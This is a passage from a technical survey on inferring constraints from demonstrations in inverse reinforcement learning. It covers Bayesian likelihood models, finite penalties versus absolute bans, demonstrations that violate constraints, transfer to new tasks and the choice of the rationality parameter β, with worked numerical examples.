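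The demonstrator can accept a sure reward of −2 or take a gamble that yields 0 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble yields −5 on average, so declining it is sensible whether or not it is allowed.

Suppose the learner extends the trajectory-level formula to this case by multiplying each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probability of its random outcome. The gamble then has a weight of 0.5 × exp(0) + 0.5 × exp(−10), or 0.500, and the sure option has a weight of exp(−2), or 0.135. Under this model, an agent with no constraint would take the gamble 79% of the time, so each refusal multiplies the odds of a ban by 4.7.

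Gleave and Toyer explain the error with a similar example, a risky shortcut that they simplify from Ziebart's thesis. The extended formula values a gamble as if the agent could choose the lucky outcome, with the logarithm of that outcome's probability added to its reward. Here that logarithm is log 0.5, or −0.69, so the model values the gamble at −0.69 instead of −5.

Under maximum causal entropy, the agent has to choose before it knows the outcome. The gamble is worth −5 and the sure option −2, so an unconstrained agent would decline the gamble 95% of the time, and each refusal gives a factor of only 1.05. The Boltzmann action model gives the same result because its values also average over outcomes and no further choices follow the gamble.

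Three refusals raise the probability of a ban from a prior of 0.1 to 0.92 with the extended formula, but only to 0.11 with either of the other models. A learner using the extended formula would soon be almost certain of a ban when the demonstrator was only being prudent.

**A shortcut.** The demonstrator first chooses between a and b. Taking b finishes the task with a total reward of 0. Taking a leads to a choice between c and d, and d finishes with a total of −5.9. After c, the demonstrator can finish through e with a total of −2 or through f with a total of −6. The demonstrator takes a, c and f, and the learner considers whether e is banned.

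In the trajectory-level model, this ban removes one unused path and reduces Z from 1.141 to 1.005. The factor is 1.13, weak evidence in favour of the ban. The Boltzmann action model scores each choice separately:

| Choice | Probability if e is allowed | Probability if e is banned | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| a instead of b | 0.119 | 0.0027 | 0.023 |
| c instead of d | 0.980 | 0.475 | 0.48 |
| f instead of e | 0.018 | 1 | 55.6 |
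| All three | 0.0021 | 0.0013 | 0.62 |

The last choice is strong evidence that e was banned, because f is four units worse. But the first choice is evidence that e was open. Taking a when b was available was a mistake either way, but it was a much larger one if e was banned, because a could then lead to nothing better than −5.9. The early evidence against the ban slightly outweighs the later evidence for it.

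Under maximum causal entropy, the factors for the three choices are 0.042, 0.48 and 55.6, and their product is 1.13. The first factor is higher than in the Boltzmann action model because a ban on e reduces the soft value of a by only 3.3, while it reduces the optimal value of a by 3.9. With e banned, d and f are almost equally good, and having two good options instead of one raises the soft value.

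In the trajectory-level model, a ban that no demonstration violates can never lower the likelihood, so the best fit bans everything unvisited. In the Boltzmann action model, a demonstration can count against a ban without visiting the banned state. The result can also depend heavily on which part of the recording is available. In this example, a fragment with only the choice of f gives a factor of 55.6 in favour of banning e, while a fragment with only the choice of a gives a factor of about 44 against it.

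So far, the learner has considered only whether e is banned. But the demonstrator also passed up b, the best option. If the learner gives b and e independent prior probabilities of 0.1 of being banned, the probability that e is banned rises to 0.60 under both models, and the disagreement between them almost disappears. A ban on b is the more obvious explanation for the demonstrator's choice of a, and once the learner considers it, that choice no longer shows that e was open.

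### Value ratios in random environments

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, adapted Scobee and Sastry's greedy search to random environments. They replaced the trajectory-level likelihood with maximum causal entropy, setting β to 1. At each round, the program has a baseline constraint set C⁰ and considers many larger sets C⁺, each with one extra ban. For every candidate, it calculates the ratio

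F(s) = exp(V_C⁺(s)) / exp(V_C⁰(s))

The ratio is 1 if the extra ban makes no difference from state s onwards, and it falls towards 0 as the ban removes more of what the agent would have done. McPherson and colleagues prove that the program can compute F backwards in time:

F_t(s) = Σ_a P(a | s, C⁰) · exp(E[log F_{t+1}(s′)])

The sum runs over the actions that C⁺ allows, and F is 1 at the end of the task. The program can calculate these ratios for all candidates during the same backward pass that produces the baseline values. It then adds the ban with the lowest F at the starting state, provided the ban is compatible with the demonstrations. Computing time grows with problem size at the same rate as in Scobee and Sastry's method.

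In a deterministic environment, F at the start is the probability that an agent with only the baseline constraints would respect the extra ban anyway. This equals 1 − p_C from the trajectory-level model, so each demonstration again gives a factor of 1/F. In a random environment, the recursion averages the logarithm of F over the possible next states, and 1/F at the start is no longer the exact Bayes factor for a particular demonstration.

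Suppose an agent has to cross a patch of ice. Half the time it slides left, where it would take a shortcut with probability 0.5, and otherwise it slides right, where it can't reach the shortcut. The learner never sees the agent take the shortcut and considers a ban on it. F is 0.5 on the left and 1 on the right, so F at the start is √0.5, or 0.71, and each demonstration gets a factor of 1.41. If the learner instead multiplies the probabilities of the agent's actual choices, a demonstration gets a factor of 2 when the agent slid left and 1 when it slid right.

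With one slide in each direction, both calculations give a total of 2. But if all ten demonstrations in a small set slid right, the ratio at the start would give a factor of 32 in favour of the ban, although the agent never had a chance to take the shortcut. In deriving the likelihood for rewards, Gleave and Toyer show more generally that the soft values of the intermediate states cancel only if the recorded transitions match the environment's probabilities, which is a reasonable approximation for a large set of demonstrations. To get an exact posterior from a few recordings, a learner should multiply the action probabilities.

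That exact calculation can also count against a ban that nobody has violated. Suppose the agent could have avoided the ice by taking a dry path, and would have chosen either route with equal probability if the shortcut were allowed. A ban on the shortcut makes the ice less attractive. If the agent chooses the ice and slides right, the factor is 0.83. Choosing the ice suggests that the shortcut was allowed, and because the agent slid right, the learner cannot see whether it would have taken the shortcut.

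### Chance thresholds

Randomness also complicates the definition of a constraint. On a slippery floor, an agent that walks past a forbidden cell may slide into it. If the ban covers any action that could lead into the cell, the agent has no permitted way to walk past.

McPherson and colleagues therefore give each constrained state x a threshold ψ(x) between 0 and 1. An action is permitted only if its probability of leading directly to x is no higher than ψ(x). A threshold of 0 bans any action that could lead directly to x, and a threshold of 1 imposes no constraint. A demonstration can include an accidental visit to x without ruling out the constraint, because the constraint applies to the risk of the chosen action rather than its result.

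In the grid test, the agent could move in eight directions. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.9, and otherwise in one of the other seven directions at random. From a cell next to a forbidden one, a step towards the forbidden cell therefore enters it with probability 0.9, while a step in any other direction enters it with probability 0.1/7, or about 0.014. A threshold of 0.25 bans only the step towards the forbidden cell, while a threshold of 0 would ban all eight moves.

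The threshold applies to each step separately, so the total risk can still be high. An agent that took 100 steps, each from a position next to one forbidden cell, would have about a 76% chance of entering a forbidden cell at least once. Limiting the risk of the whole journey would require a different kind of constraint.

When the threshold ψ(x) is unknown, McPherson and colleagues set it to the highest risk of entering x among the recorded actions, which is the lowest value the demonstrations allow. They also set a minimum so that every state next to x has a permitted action. They choose the lowest value because lowering the threshold never increases F. This is the familiar preference for banning whatever the demonstrator did not do, applied to risks instead of states. A demonstrator who took only small risks may have had no reason to take larger ones, and a posterior over thresholds would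 account for that possibility.

The test used 100 simulated demonstrations from an agent that tried to minimise distance and chose its actions from the same softmax model as the learner. The first three bans greatly increased the likelihood, and the gains were much smaller after the fourth. The first five bans were correct, but the sixth, at the edge of the area the demonstrators had visited, was wrong. Some true constraints outside that area remained undetected.

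This shows that the search works on a slippery grid when the model of the demonstrator is right. It doesn't show that the learner can infer how much risk people accept, because the researchers fixed the threshold at 0.25 for both the demonstrator and the candidates. They also suggest that human experts may weigh probabilities differently from the model. If people avoid a risky area more than its average reward justifies, the learner may mistake their caution for a constraint.

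### A posterior from single actions

McPherson and colleagues looked for one best constraint set, while Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (BICRL), by Papadimitriou and colleagues, uses action probabilities to infer a posterior. In a space with n states, each candidate is a list of n zeros and ones that marks which states are constrained. Even a 9-by-9 grid has 2⁸¹ (about 2.4 × 10²⁴) candidates, so BICRL samples them instead of scoring them all. Each sample also includes a value for the penalty of entering a constrained state.

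According to Liu and colleagues, who describe the method in their survey, BICRL gives a demonstration the probability

P(D | C) = constant × ∏ exp(Q_C(s, a)) / exp(V_C(s))

where Q_C and V_C are the soft values of maximum causal entropy. The constant contains the environment's own transition probabilities, which are the same under every constraint set and so have no effect on the posterior. There is no separate β in this formula, so the scale of the rewards determines how rational the demonstrator is. Doubling every reward has the same effect as raising β from 1 to 2.

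Using soft values would affect what BICRL concludes from a given demonstration. For a complete demonstration in a deterministic environment with absolute bans, the soft-value formula gives the same likelihood as the trajectory-level model. It would give a factor of 11 in the ten-path comparison, where the Boltzmann action likelihood gives 2.

The survey describes two ways to summarise the posterior. A learner can report the most probable constraint set, or it can average the sampled sets to estimate the probability that each state is constrained. In the three-route example after one trip, the most probable set contains no further bans, but the average gives x a 0.29 probability of being constrained.

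The survey also describes BICRL as using the posterior from one run as the prior for the next. This is valid under Bayes' rule if each run uses new demonstrations. A learner that updated repeatedly on the same demonstrations would count their evidence several times and become too confident.

Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL infers constraints more accurately than earlier approaches and that the resulting policies are safer. To save computing time, they also propose a hierarchical version that infers constraints separately in different parts of the environment and then combines them. A likelihood for single actions suits this version because the part of a recording within one region can serve as evidence on its own. Researchers have mainly validated BICRL on discrete states, and Liu and colleagues describe extending it to continuous states as an open problem.

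### Continuous spaces

Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, brought causal entropy to environments with continuous states and actions. They train one neural network to choose actions and another to identify features of the current state and action. The constraint is a cost that the program calculates from these features and subtracts from the reward at each step. The program raises the cost of features that appear more often in its own behaviour than in the demonstrations, and then retrains the policy. The result is a single cost function rather than a posterior. (Baert and colleagues use β for the weight on entropy, which corresponds to 1/β here.)

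The causal method was compared with two methods that assume trajectory-level maximum entropy. The tests used a grid world and varied the probability that the environment would ignore the agent's action and move it to a random neighbouring cell. *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior* (Baert, 2025) lists probabilities from 0 to 0.5. As randomness increased, the causal method earned slightly less reward and broke slightly more constraints. The trajectory-level methods worked about as well as the causal method at low randomness but failed at higher levels.

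We would expect this result from the gamble comparison, but the experiment doesn't show that the likelihood caused it, since the programs also differ in how they represent and train the constraint. Baert and colleagues measured reward and violations rather than whether each learned constraint was correct.

The causal method had a larger advantage in a driving simulation that used recordings of traffic on German highways, where other drivers behave unpredictably. The constraint was a minimum distance to other vehicles in one version and a maximum speed in the other. The causal method did much better than the alternatives in both, but no method eliminated violations. Even a driver trained with the true constraints still violated them at times, because some recorded situations already broke the constraint at the start.

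## When a demonstration breaks the constraint

People sometimes break rules they accept. A driver who never means to cross a solid line may still drift over it once in a hundred trips. If the demonstrations include that trip, the learner's conclusion depends on whether its likelihood treats the constraint as an absolute ban or as a penalty (a finite loss of reward for entering a constrained state).

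### One slip under an absolute ban

Under the trajectory-level likelihood, one trajectory that violates C reduces C's posterior probability to zero, no matter how many others respect C, and no later demonstration can raise it.

Models of single actions have the same problem, because one banned action makes the whole product zero. With these models, though, a learner that suspects a slip can delete that one choice and keep the rest of the recording, whereas a trajectory-level learner has to delete the whole trajectory. But to know which choices were slips, the learner would already have to know the constraint. McPherson and colleagues' chance thresholds help only when the environment pushes the demonstrator into a forbidden state, not when the demonstrator steps into it.

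In the three-route example, suppose that x is off limits and the demonstrator takes y nine times and x once. An absolute ban on x now has probability zero, so the learner is certain that x is open. But at β = 1, an agent with no constraint would produce this split in only about one of every 21,000 sets of ten trips. The posterior doesn't show this poor fit because it only compares the hypotheses the learner started with.

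A violation does less damage when the candidate constraints are different positions of one boundary. If a robot must stay within 3 metres of a wall and once strays to 3.4 metres, the learner rules out the true limit but can still infer a limit of 3.4 metres. When the constraint is a single forbidden cell, there may be no remaining candidate close to the true one.

### One slip under a finite penalty

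The alternative is to leave every trajectory feasible and subtract a penalty w each time the demonstrator enters a constrained state:

P(ξ | C, w) = exp(β(R(ξ) − w·n(ξ))) / Z(C, w)

Here n(ξ) is the number of violations in the trajectory, and Z(C, w) sums the numerator over all trajectories, including those that violate the constraint. When w = 0, the constraint has no effect, and as w grows, the model approaches an absolute ban. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) uses a penalty of this kind.

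Suppose each violating trajectory pays the penalty once, and k of the N demonstrations violate C. The Bayes factor for the penalty over no constraint is then

exp(−βwk) / (1 − p_C(1 − exp(−βw)))^N

where p_C is again the probability that an unconstrained agent would violate C. The numerator is the cost of the slips. The denominator rewards the hypothesis for predicting that violations would be rare. With no slips and an infinite penalty, the expression becomes 1/(1 − p_C)^N, the factor for an absolute ban.

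With β = 1 and a penalty of 10 on x, the total reward of the route through x falls from −4 to −14:

| Route taken | Probability with no constraint | Probability with a penalty of 10 on x | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0.265 | 0.952 | 3.59 |
| x | 0.721 | 0.00012 | 0.00016 |

Nine trips through y multiply the odds of the penalty by about 98,800, and the one trip through x divides them by about 6,100, leaving a net factor of 16 in favour of the penalty. With a prior of 0.1, the probability that x is constrained falls from above 0.999 before the trip through x to 0.64 after it. It takes about seven trips through y to offset one through x.

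A smaller penalty fits these ten trips much better:

| Penalty on x | Expected share of trips through x | Factor after ten trips through y | Factor after nine through y and one through x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 440 | 160 |
| 3 | 11% | 106,000 | 5,300 |
| 5 | 1.7% | 299,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 0.012% | 355,000 | 16 |
| 15 | 0.00008% | 355,000 | 0.11 |
| absolute ban | 0 | 355,000 | 0 |

If the demonstrator never slips, a larger penalty always fits at least as well, but the improvement soon becomes negligible. After ten clean trips, the likelihood under an absolute ban is only 1.2 times the likelihood under a penalty of 5. One slip in ten trips limits how large the penalty can plausibly be. The best fit is then a penalty of about 3.1, which gives each trip a one-in-ten chance of going through x. A penalty above about 12.8 fits the ten trips worse than no constraint does.

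A learner that fixes the penalty in advance can therefore underestimate the probability of a real constraint if it sets the penalty too high. Treating the penalty as unknown too can correct this. If the five finite penalties in the table are equally probable beforehand, the average factor is about 1,500, which raises the probability that x is constrained from 0.1 to 0.994. BICRL samples the penalty along with the constraint set. *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar) lists the ability to learn from suboptimal demonstrations among the method's advantages.

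### What a finite penalty gives up

A single visit proves that a state is allowed if constraints are absolute bans, but is only evidence that it is allowed if they are finite penalties. If the learner puts the same penalty on x, y and z, every route loses the same amount and the route probabilities don't change. No number of trips can then distinguish this hypothesis from having no constraint. Only the prior separates them, and here it strongly favours no constraint (0.729 against 0.001).

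The penalty also depends on how the learner counts violations. Suppose a finer map divides x into two cells, each with a penalty of 10. One crossing then incurs a penalty of 20, and the same ten trips count against the constraint by about 1,400 to 1 instead of favouring it by 16 to 1. To avoid this, the learner could apply the penalty once per crossing or scale it to the length of a step.

For models of single actions, the evidence from a violation also depends on when the demonstrator could still have avoided it. Suppose a wrong turn leads into a corridor whose only exit passes through x. The wrong turn is strong evidence against a penalty on x, because it commits the demonstrator to incurring that penalty. Walking on through x is no evidence, because the demonstrator had no other action available. A fragment that begins inside the corridor therefore shows a violation but has a Bayes factor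 of 1.

### Scores inside a logarithm

Anwar and colleagues set out to learn absolute bans, but the scores that their neural network gives to state-action pairs are in effect finite penalties. The score of a trajectory, ζ(ξ), is the product of the scores of its steps. It replaces the factor of 1 or 0 in the trajectory-level likelihood, so the log-likelihood of one demonstration is

βR(ξ) + log ζ(ξ) − log Σ exp(βR(ξ′)) ζ(ξ′)

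where the sum runs over all trajectories ξ′ (or is an integral in a continuous space). A score of ζ lowers the log-likelihood's first part by −log ζ, exactly as a penalty of −log(ζ)/β would. At β = 1, a score of 0.05 is a penalty of 3, and a penalty of 10 requires a score of about 0.00005. The network's output never reaches 0, so a slip cannot make the likelihood zero.

The training rule lowers a step's score when the learner's own agent takes that step more often, on average, than the demonstrators do, and raises it when the agent takes it less often. In the three-route example, it would stop adjusting x's score when the agent used x on one trip in ten. The score would then be 0.043, which corresponds to the same best-fitting penalty of 3.1 as before. The extra term that pushes all scores towards 1 would make the penalty somewhat smaller.

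Because the scores multiply, a long journey can have a low total score even when every step scores close to 1. A hundred steps with scores of 0.99 have a product of 0.37, the same as a penalty of 1 at β = 1. A learner that considers each score separately would find almost nothing wrong with any of these steps.

Anwar and colleagues also relax the ban when they train an agent to obey the scores. They allow a very small average cost, because a limit of zero would rule out every policy when every step scores below 1. Liu and colleagues present the same likelihood with an adjustable weight on the log term. A larger weight makes the penalty for the same score harsher, so a score can't be interpreted without its weight.

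### Constraints that hold on average

An apparent violation may not be a mistake if the rule only limits how often something happens. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee et al., 2022) gives the example of a limit of 3 units of energy. An absolute constraint applies this limit to every trajectory, while a "soft" constraint, as the paper uses the term, applies it to the average, so some trajectories may use 4 units as long as the average stays within 3. Similarly, if each use of x counts as 1 toward an average limit of 0.1 per trip, a demonstrator who takes x once in ten trips meets the limit exactly.

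Their method fixes the limit and learns the cost of each state-action pair. It finds the policy that earns the most reward within the limit, then raises the costs of the policies it has found so far while keeping the average cost of the demonstrations within the limit. It repeats these steps until the learned behaviour is close to the demonstrator's. The theoretical version converges to the demonstrator's policy if no other policy earns the same reward, but the practical version has no such guarantee.

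Gaurav and colleagues tested it on two grid worlds and two versions of a task in which a cart balances a pole. The mean squared error of the learned constraint was between 0.02 and 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 when they ran Anwar and colleagues' method. They acknowledge that the older method may have needed more careful tuning. They also expect their method to go wrong if the demonstrators are bad at the task, because it would look for a constraint that made the demonstrators' behaviour optimal.

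This procedure has no likelihood, so it can't produce a posterior. But we can get a likelihood by adding a limit on the average number of violations to the maximum-entropy derivation. The limit adds a multiplier, and the solution is the penalty formula above, with this multiplier equal to βw. In the three-route example, a limit of one trip in ten through x gives a penalty of 3.1, and a limit of one in a hundred gives 5.5.

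The two descriptions give different predictions when the task changes. Suppose the route through x improves from −4 to −2. An agent with the average limit still takes x on 10% of trips, which now requires a penalty of 5.1, while an agent that keeps the old penalty takes x on 45%.

### Tests with violating demonstrations

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests four methods on demonstrations that break the true constraint. The main example is a simulated two-legged robot, the Half-Cheetah, which earns reward for the distance it covers. It moves more easily backwards than forwards, but the constraint forbids going more than 3 units behind the origin. The researchers inserted random actions while generating the demonstrations to create violations, producing datasets in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained at least one.

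For each method, they measured how often the trained robot broke the constraint and how much reward it collected before doing so. With clean demonstrations, the results already varied widely:

| Method | Runs that broke the constraint | Reward before any violation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, one score per step | 40% | 3,025 |
| Maximum entropy, a distribution over scores | 0% | 3,806 |
| Classifier that separates demonstrations from the agent's behaviour | 47% | 870 |
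| Adversarial imitation with the log score added to the reward | 0% | 3,478 |

As the share of violating demonstrations rose, the robots generally broke the constraint more often and earned less reward. Performance fell most for the classifier and the adversarial method. The maximum-entropy method with one score per step was the most robust, although its performance dropped significantly when 80% of the demonstrations violated the constraint. The ranking was different on clean data, where this same method broke the constraint in 40% of runs.

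The percentages count trajectories rather than steps, so a trajectory with one bad step in 1,000 counts the same as one that stays in the forbidden region throughout. If each bad step carries a penalty, the two trajectories are very different evidence. All four methods also learn graded scores, so the test doesn't show how an exact ban would have performed.

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reused these datasets to compare the maximum-entropy and adversarial methods with their own. The adversarial method earned no reward before its first violation at any of the three levels. The other two rarely broke the constraint, even at 80%. Hugessen et al.'s method tended to earn more than the maximum-entropy one, but the difference was statistically significant only at 20%. They averaged only the middle half of the runs,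 which may partly explain why the maximum-entropy method looks better here than in the benchmark. Both experiments suggest that graded scores can still work despite many violations, but neither supports a precise ranking of the methods.

### Is a penalty still a constraint?

Their own method learns a penalty as part of the reward, so it faces an objection that applies to any finite penalty. If breaking a rule only lowers the reward, a large enough gain will justify breaking it. In the earlier example, an extra loss of 1.5 stopped deterring the agent once the detour earned 8 instead of 9. Liu and colleagues show more generally that, for any positive η, a penalty of 1 + η explains the original behaviour but fails in a new task where the detour earns 9 − 2η. A larger penalty takes a larger change in the task to overcome, but some change will always be enough.

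Clean demonstrations can't show how large the penalty should be, since they hardly distinguish a penalty of 5 from an absolute ban. A learner that picks either one is therefore relying on its assumptions to decide how an agent should behave in the new task.

Hugessen and colleagues argue that learning a reward can still replace learning a constraint. Standard methods adjust three things in nested loops: a cost function c, a multiplier λ that makes the cost large enough to enforce the limit, and a policy that maximises the reward minus λc. The multiplier is redundant if, for every cost function the learner may choose, it may also choose any positive multiple of that function. For example, a cost of 2 with a multiplier of 5 has the same effect as a cost of 10 with a multiplier of 1. Without the multiplier, the problem is ordinary reward learning. The argument fails if the cost must lie between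 0 and 1, because the learner then can't scale it up enough to replace a large multiplier.

They tested this on the benchmark's five simulated robots. Even a basic version violated the constraints less often than the maximum-entropy method on most summary measures, and a version with several additions also earned significantly more reward. The results varied a lot between runs, and the two programs trained their policies with different algorithms, so the researchers conclude only that learning a reward can be competitive.

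Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine what happens when the learner moves to a new environment. They agree that a reward correction is easier to learn. Their upper bound on the samples needed is larger for constraints by a factor that grows as 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor applied to later rewards. At γ = 0.9, this is a factor of 100. The extra samples are used to find which actions would have earned more than the demonstrator's, since a constraint has to explain why the demonstrator avoided them.

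In return, they prove that a learned absolute constraint keeps the agent out of any state-action pair that is a tempting violation in both the old and the new environment. A reward correction does not guarantee this, because it fails when moving to the new environment raises the value of an unsafe action, relative to the safe ones, by more than the margin the correction created.

Their experiments used four grid worlds. The reward for reaching the goal was 1 in the original environments and 2, 7, 7 or 15 in the new ones, where the agent's moves were also twice as likely to be random. The reward corrections worked in the original environments but led to unsafe policies in the new ones, while the learned constraints led to safe policies that earned about as much reward as the expert. A larger goal reward can have this effect because, with discounting, it increases the benefit of arriving sooner.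 At γ = 0.9, arriving after five steps instead of eight adds 0.16 to the return if the goal reward is 1, but 2.4 if it is 15. A penalty that lowers the return by 0.5 would therefore deter the shortcut only in the first case.

This result doesn't directly refute Hugessen and colleagues, who would transfer the learned cost function differently. They would treat it as a constraint in the new task, with a new multiplier large enough to enforce the limit. On this basis, they claim that learning a reward loses nothing in transfer. Yue and colleagues tested corrections that stayed the same size. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the learner carries over, because a cost can work like a ban if it can grow with the reward for breaking the limit.

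Rescaling also magnifies errors in the learned cost. Suppose the cost is 1 in a dangerous state and 0.01 in a harmless one that no demonstrator visited. Multiplying both by 1,000 puts a penalty of 10 on the harmless state. The version with additions reduces such errors by pushing costs towards zero, but only in states that demonstrators visited. If a demonstrator entered a forbidden state by mistake, this lowers the cost of that state too. Liu and colleagues add that finding the right multiplier amounts to solving the constrained problem, so rescaling may save less effort than it seems to.

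Explicit constraints can also fail to transfer. Anwar and colleagues applied constraints learned from a four-legged robot to a simpler robot and to a four-legged one with two disabled legs. On the original robot, an adversarial method that added the log score to the reward had matched their own method. After the transfer, the adversarial method's constraints prevented violations, but the robots earned less reward than if they had ignored constraints, probably because the method had banned too much. The constraints from Anwar and colleagues' method let both robots perform as well as an expert. Even so, a change of body can make a correct ban too strict, as in the earlier example of the car with better brakes.

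The case for constraints is also weaker when they hold only on average. Yue and colleagues show that constraints then no longer guarantee safety, because an agent may visit any state if it does so rarely or late enough. The learned cost still holds up better than a fixed correction when the reward changes, but changes in how the environment responds to actions can offset this advantage.

A Bayesian learner can use different penalties for inference and planning. It can use a finite penalty to allow for slips, calculate the probability that x is constrained, and then forbid x in the new task if that probability is high enough. The penalty then describes how reliably the demonstrator obeyed, and the choice of threshold accounts for the harm a violation would cause. But this assumes that x was off limits in the first place. The ten trips don't show whether the demonstrator merely dislikes x or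 must avoid it but slips on one trip in ten, because a penalty of about 3 can fit both equally well. Banning x would be needlessly strict in the first case, while keeping the small penalty could be dangerous in the second.

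## The rationality temperature

For the demonstrator who passed through x on one of ten trips, the best-fitting penalty was 3.1 with β set to 1. The same demonstrations give a best-fitting penalty of 17 at β = 0.1 and 1.4 at β = 5. β is an assumption about how closely the demonstrator follows the nominal reward, and it affects which states a learner suspects are constrained and how strongly.

### What β measures

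Under the trajectory-level likelihood, one route is ten times as probable as another when its reward is higher by 2.3/β. That is 2.3 units at β = 1, 23 units at β = 0.1 and less than half a unit at β = 5.

At β = 0, the demonstrator ignores reward and takes each of the three routes a third of the time. The learner can still find constraints, because a random demonstrator would eventually try every open route. Five trips through y multiply the odds of a ban on x and the odds of a ban on z by 7.6 each.

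As β goes to infinity, the demonstrator becomes the perfect optimiser that Chou and colleagues assumed. Under that assumption, if the demonstrator takes y on one trip and z on the next, no constraint set can account for both, because the trip through z would be optimal only if y were off limits, and the first trip used y. Every hypothesis then has probability zero, so the posterior is undefined.

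β has units, because it always appears multiplied by the reward. Suppose the rewards of −4, −5 and −8 are travel times in minutes. If the learner switches to seconds, β has to fall from 1 to 1/60 to describe the same person. A learner that forgets this and keeps β = 1 expects someone to prefer y to x about once in 10²⁶ trips.

Scobee and Sastry leave β out of most of their formulas because a suitably scaled reward can absorb it. This is correct, but the choice of reward units then becomes an assumption about rationality. The length of the task has a similar effect. If all three routes were ten times as long, x would be better than y by ten units instead of one, and a demonstrator with β = 1 would almost always take the best route.

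If the learner doesn't know the reward either, it can't recover β. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes this problem in competitive games, where a very rational player with little at stake behaves exactly like an irrational one with a lot at stake. Constraint inference avoids the problem by fixing the nominal reward in advance.

However, fixing the reward also prevents the learner from compensating for a wrong β by rescaling the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an expert whose β differs from the learner's assumption behaves like an expert with the assumed β and a rescaled reward. A learner that infers the reward can therefore learn the right reward on the wrong scale, which leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged. A learner with a fixed nominal reward has to attribute the mismatch to constraints instead.

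### Error or ignorance

Suppose we add an independent random amount to each route's reward, drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with a spread proportional to 1/β. If the demonstrator takes the route with the highest total, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the softmax. The random amount could represent a mistake, such as misjudging a distance, or a real preference that the nominal reward leaves out.

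Stocking and colleagues adopted the second reading in 2021, but they also recommend the model for human demonstrators because people tend to act suboptimally, which sounds more like the first reading. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) describes the coefficient as the learner's degree of confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose the best actions. That description mixes a fact about the demonstrator with a fact about the learner.

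The two readings give the same probabilities for a single choice but differ over repeated trips. If the driver has a stable preference, such as a dislike of one road, five trips provide only as much evidence as one. At β = 1, the factor for a ban on x is then 3.59, instead of the 596 that five independent choices would give.

Five trips by five different people would give a factor of 596 on either reading, as long as their preferences are independent. Recording several people is therefore better than recording one person several times. A β fitted to one person's day-to-day variation may be too high, because it leaves out that person's consistent preferences that the learner doesn't know about.

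### Which states look suspicious

In the table, the demonstrator takes y five times, and each trip counts as a separate observation. The Bayes factors compare a ban on one cell with no ban. The probabilities use the prior of 0.1 per cell and allow for bans on both cells at once.

| β | Factor for x | Factor for z | Probability that x is off limits | Probability that z is off limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
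| 0 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 11.7 | 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 596 | 1.07 | 0.985 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 1.00 | nearly 1 | 0.10 |

At β = 0.1, an unconstrained demonstrator would take z on 26% of trips, so five trips without it are slightly surprising. At β = 5, the demonstrator would take z about twice in a billion trips, so its absence is negligible evidence of a constraint. The factor for x instead grows with β, because an unconstrained demonstrator who follows the reward more closely is less likely to pass up the best route.

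A learner that assumes a low β therefore finds weak evidence of a ban on each state the demonstrator didn't visit, while one that assumes a high β finds very strong evidence for a few tempting states and none for the rest. For a second-best route, the evidence peaks at an intermediate β. If the demonstrator had avoided y instead, the evidence for a ban on y would have been strongest at about β = 0.27.

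### False alarms in both directions

Suppose that nothing is off limits and the demonstrator's true β is 0.1. This demonstrator takes x on 39% of trips and avoids it on five trips in a row with probability 0.086, or about 1 in 12. A learner that assumes β = 5 assigns those five avoidances a probability of only 1 in 74 billion if x is allowed. Even with a prior probability of 0.1 that x is forbidden, the learner's posterior probability is almost 1.

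A demonstrator with β = 5 would hardly ever go through z, but even trips through z don't lower this learner's factor for x. More data usually corrects the mistake, because the demonstrator will eventually go through x and rule out the ban. The chance of avoiding x for twenty trips is about 0.00005. The risk is greatest with few demonstrations, which is often all a learner has.

Assuming too low a β leads to a different false alarm. Suppose again that nothing is off limits, but the demonstrator's true β is 5 and the learner assumes 0.1. The demonstrator goes through x five times, which happens in 97% of such cases. A demonstrator as erratic as the learner assumes would probably have tried the other routes, so the learner treats their absence as evidence that they are off limits. It assigns this a probability of 0.61 for y and 0.49 for z, compared with about 0.10 each if it had assumed the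 correct β.

More data makes this error worse, because the demonstrator has no reason to visit y or z. After twenty trips through x, the learner puts both probabilities above 0.999. The harm may be small, since an agent that obeys these bans will still take the best route, but it becomes serious when the task changes and the agent needs y.

### Choosing a value

The usual approach is to fix β by hand. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the value as known, notes that this is a common convention, and lists it as a limitation because demonstrations from different experts or institutions can have different levels of noise. With several demonstrators, a learner can fix a separate value for each. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) analyses a baseline that does this by converting each demonstrator's declared level of suboptimality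 into a β before fitting the reward. Someone still has to declare the levels and choose the conversion.

A learner that uses a hand-picked β should at least repeat the calculation with other values. In the table above, x is more likely than z to be forbidden at every β above 0, while the evidence that z is forbidden disappears once β reaches 1. The suspicion that x is forbidden is therefore fairly robust, but its strength depends on β.

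A better option is to calibrate β on recordings of the demonstrator doing a task with no hidden constraints. Under the trajectory-level model, the best-fitting β makes the model's average reward equal the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator's average reward over twenty unconstrained trips is −5.4, β is about 0.1.

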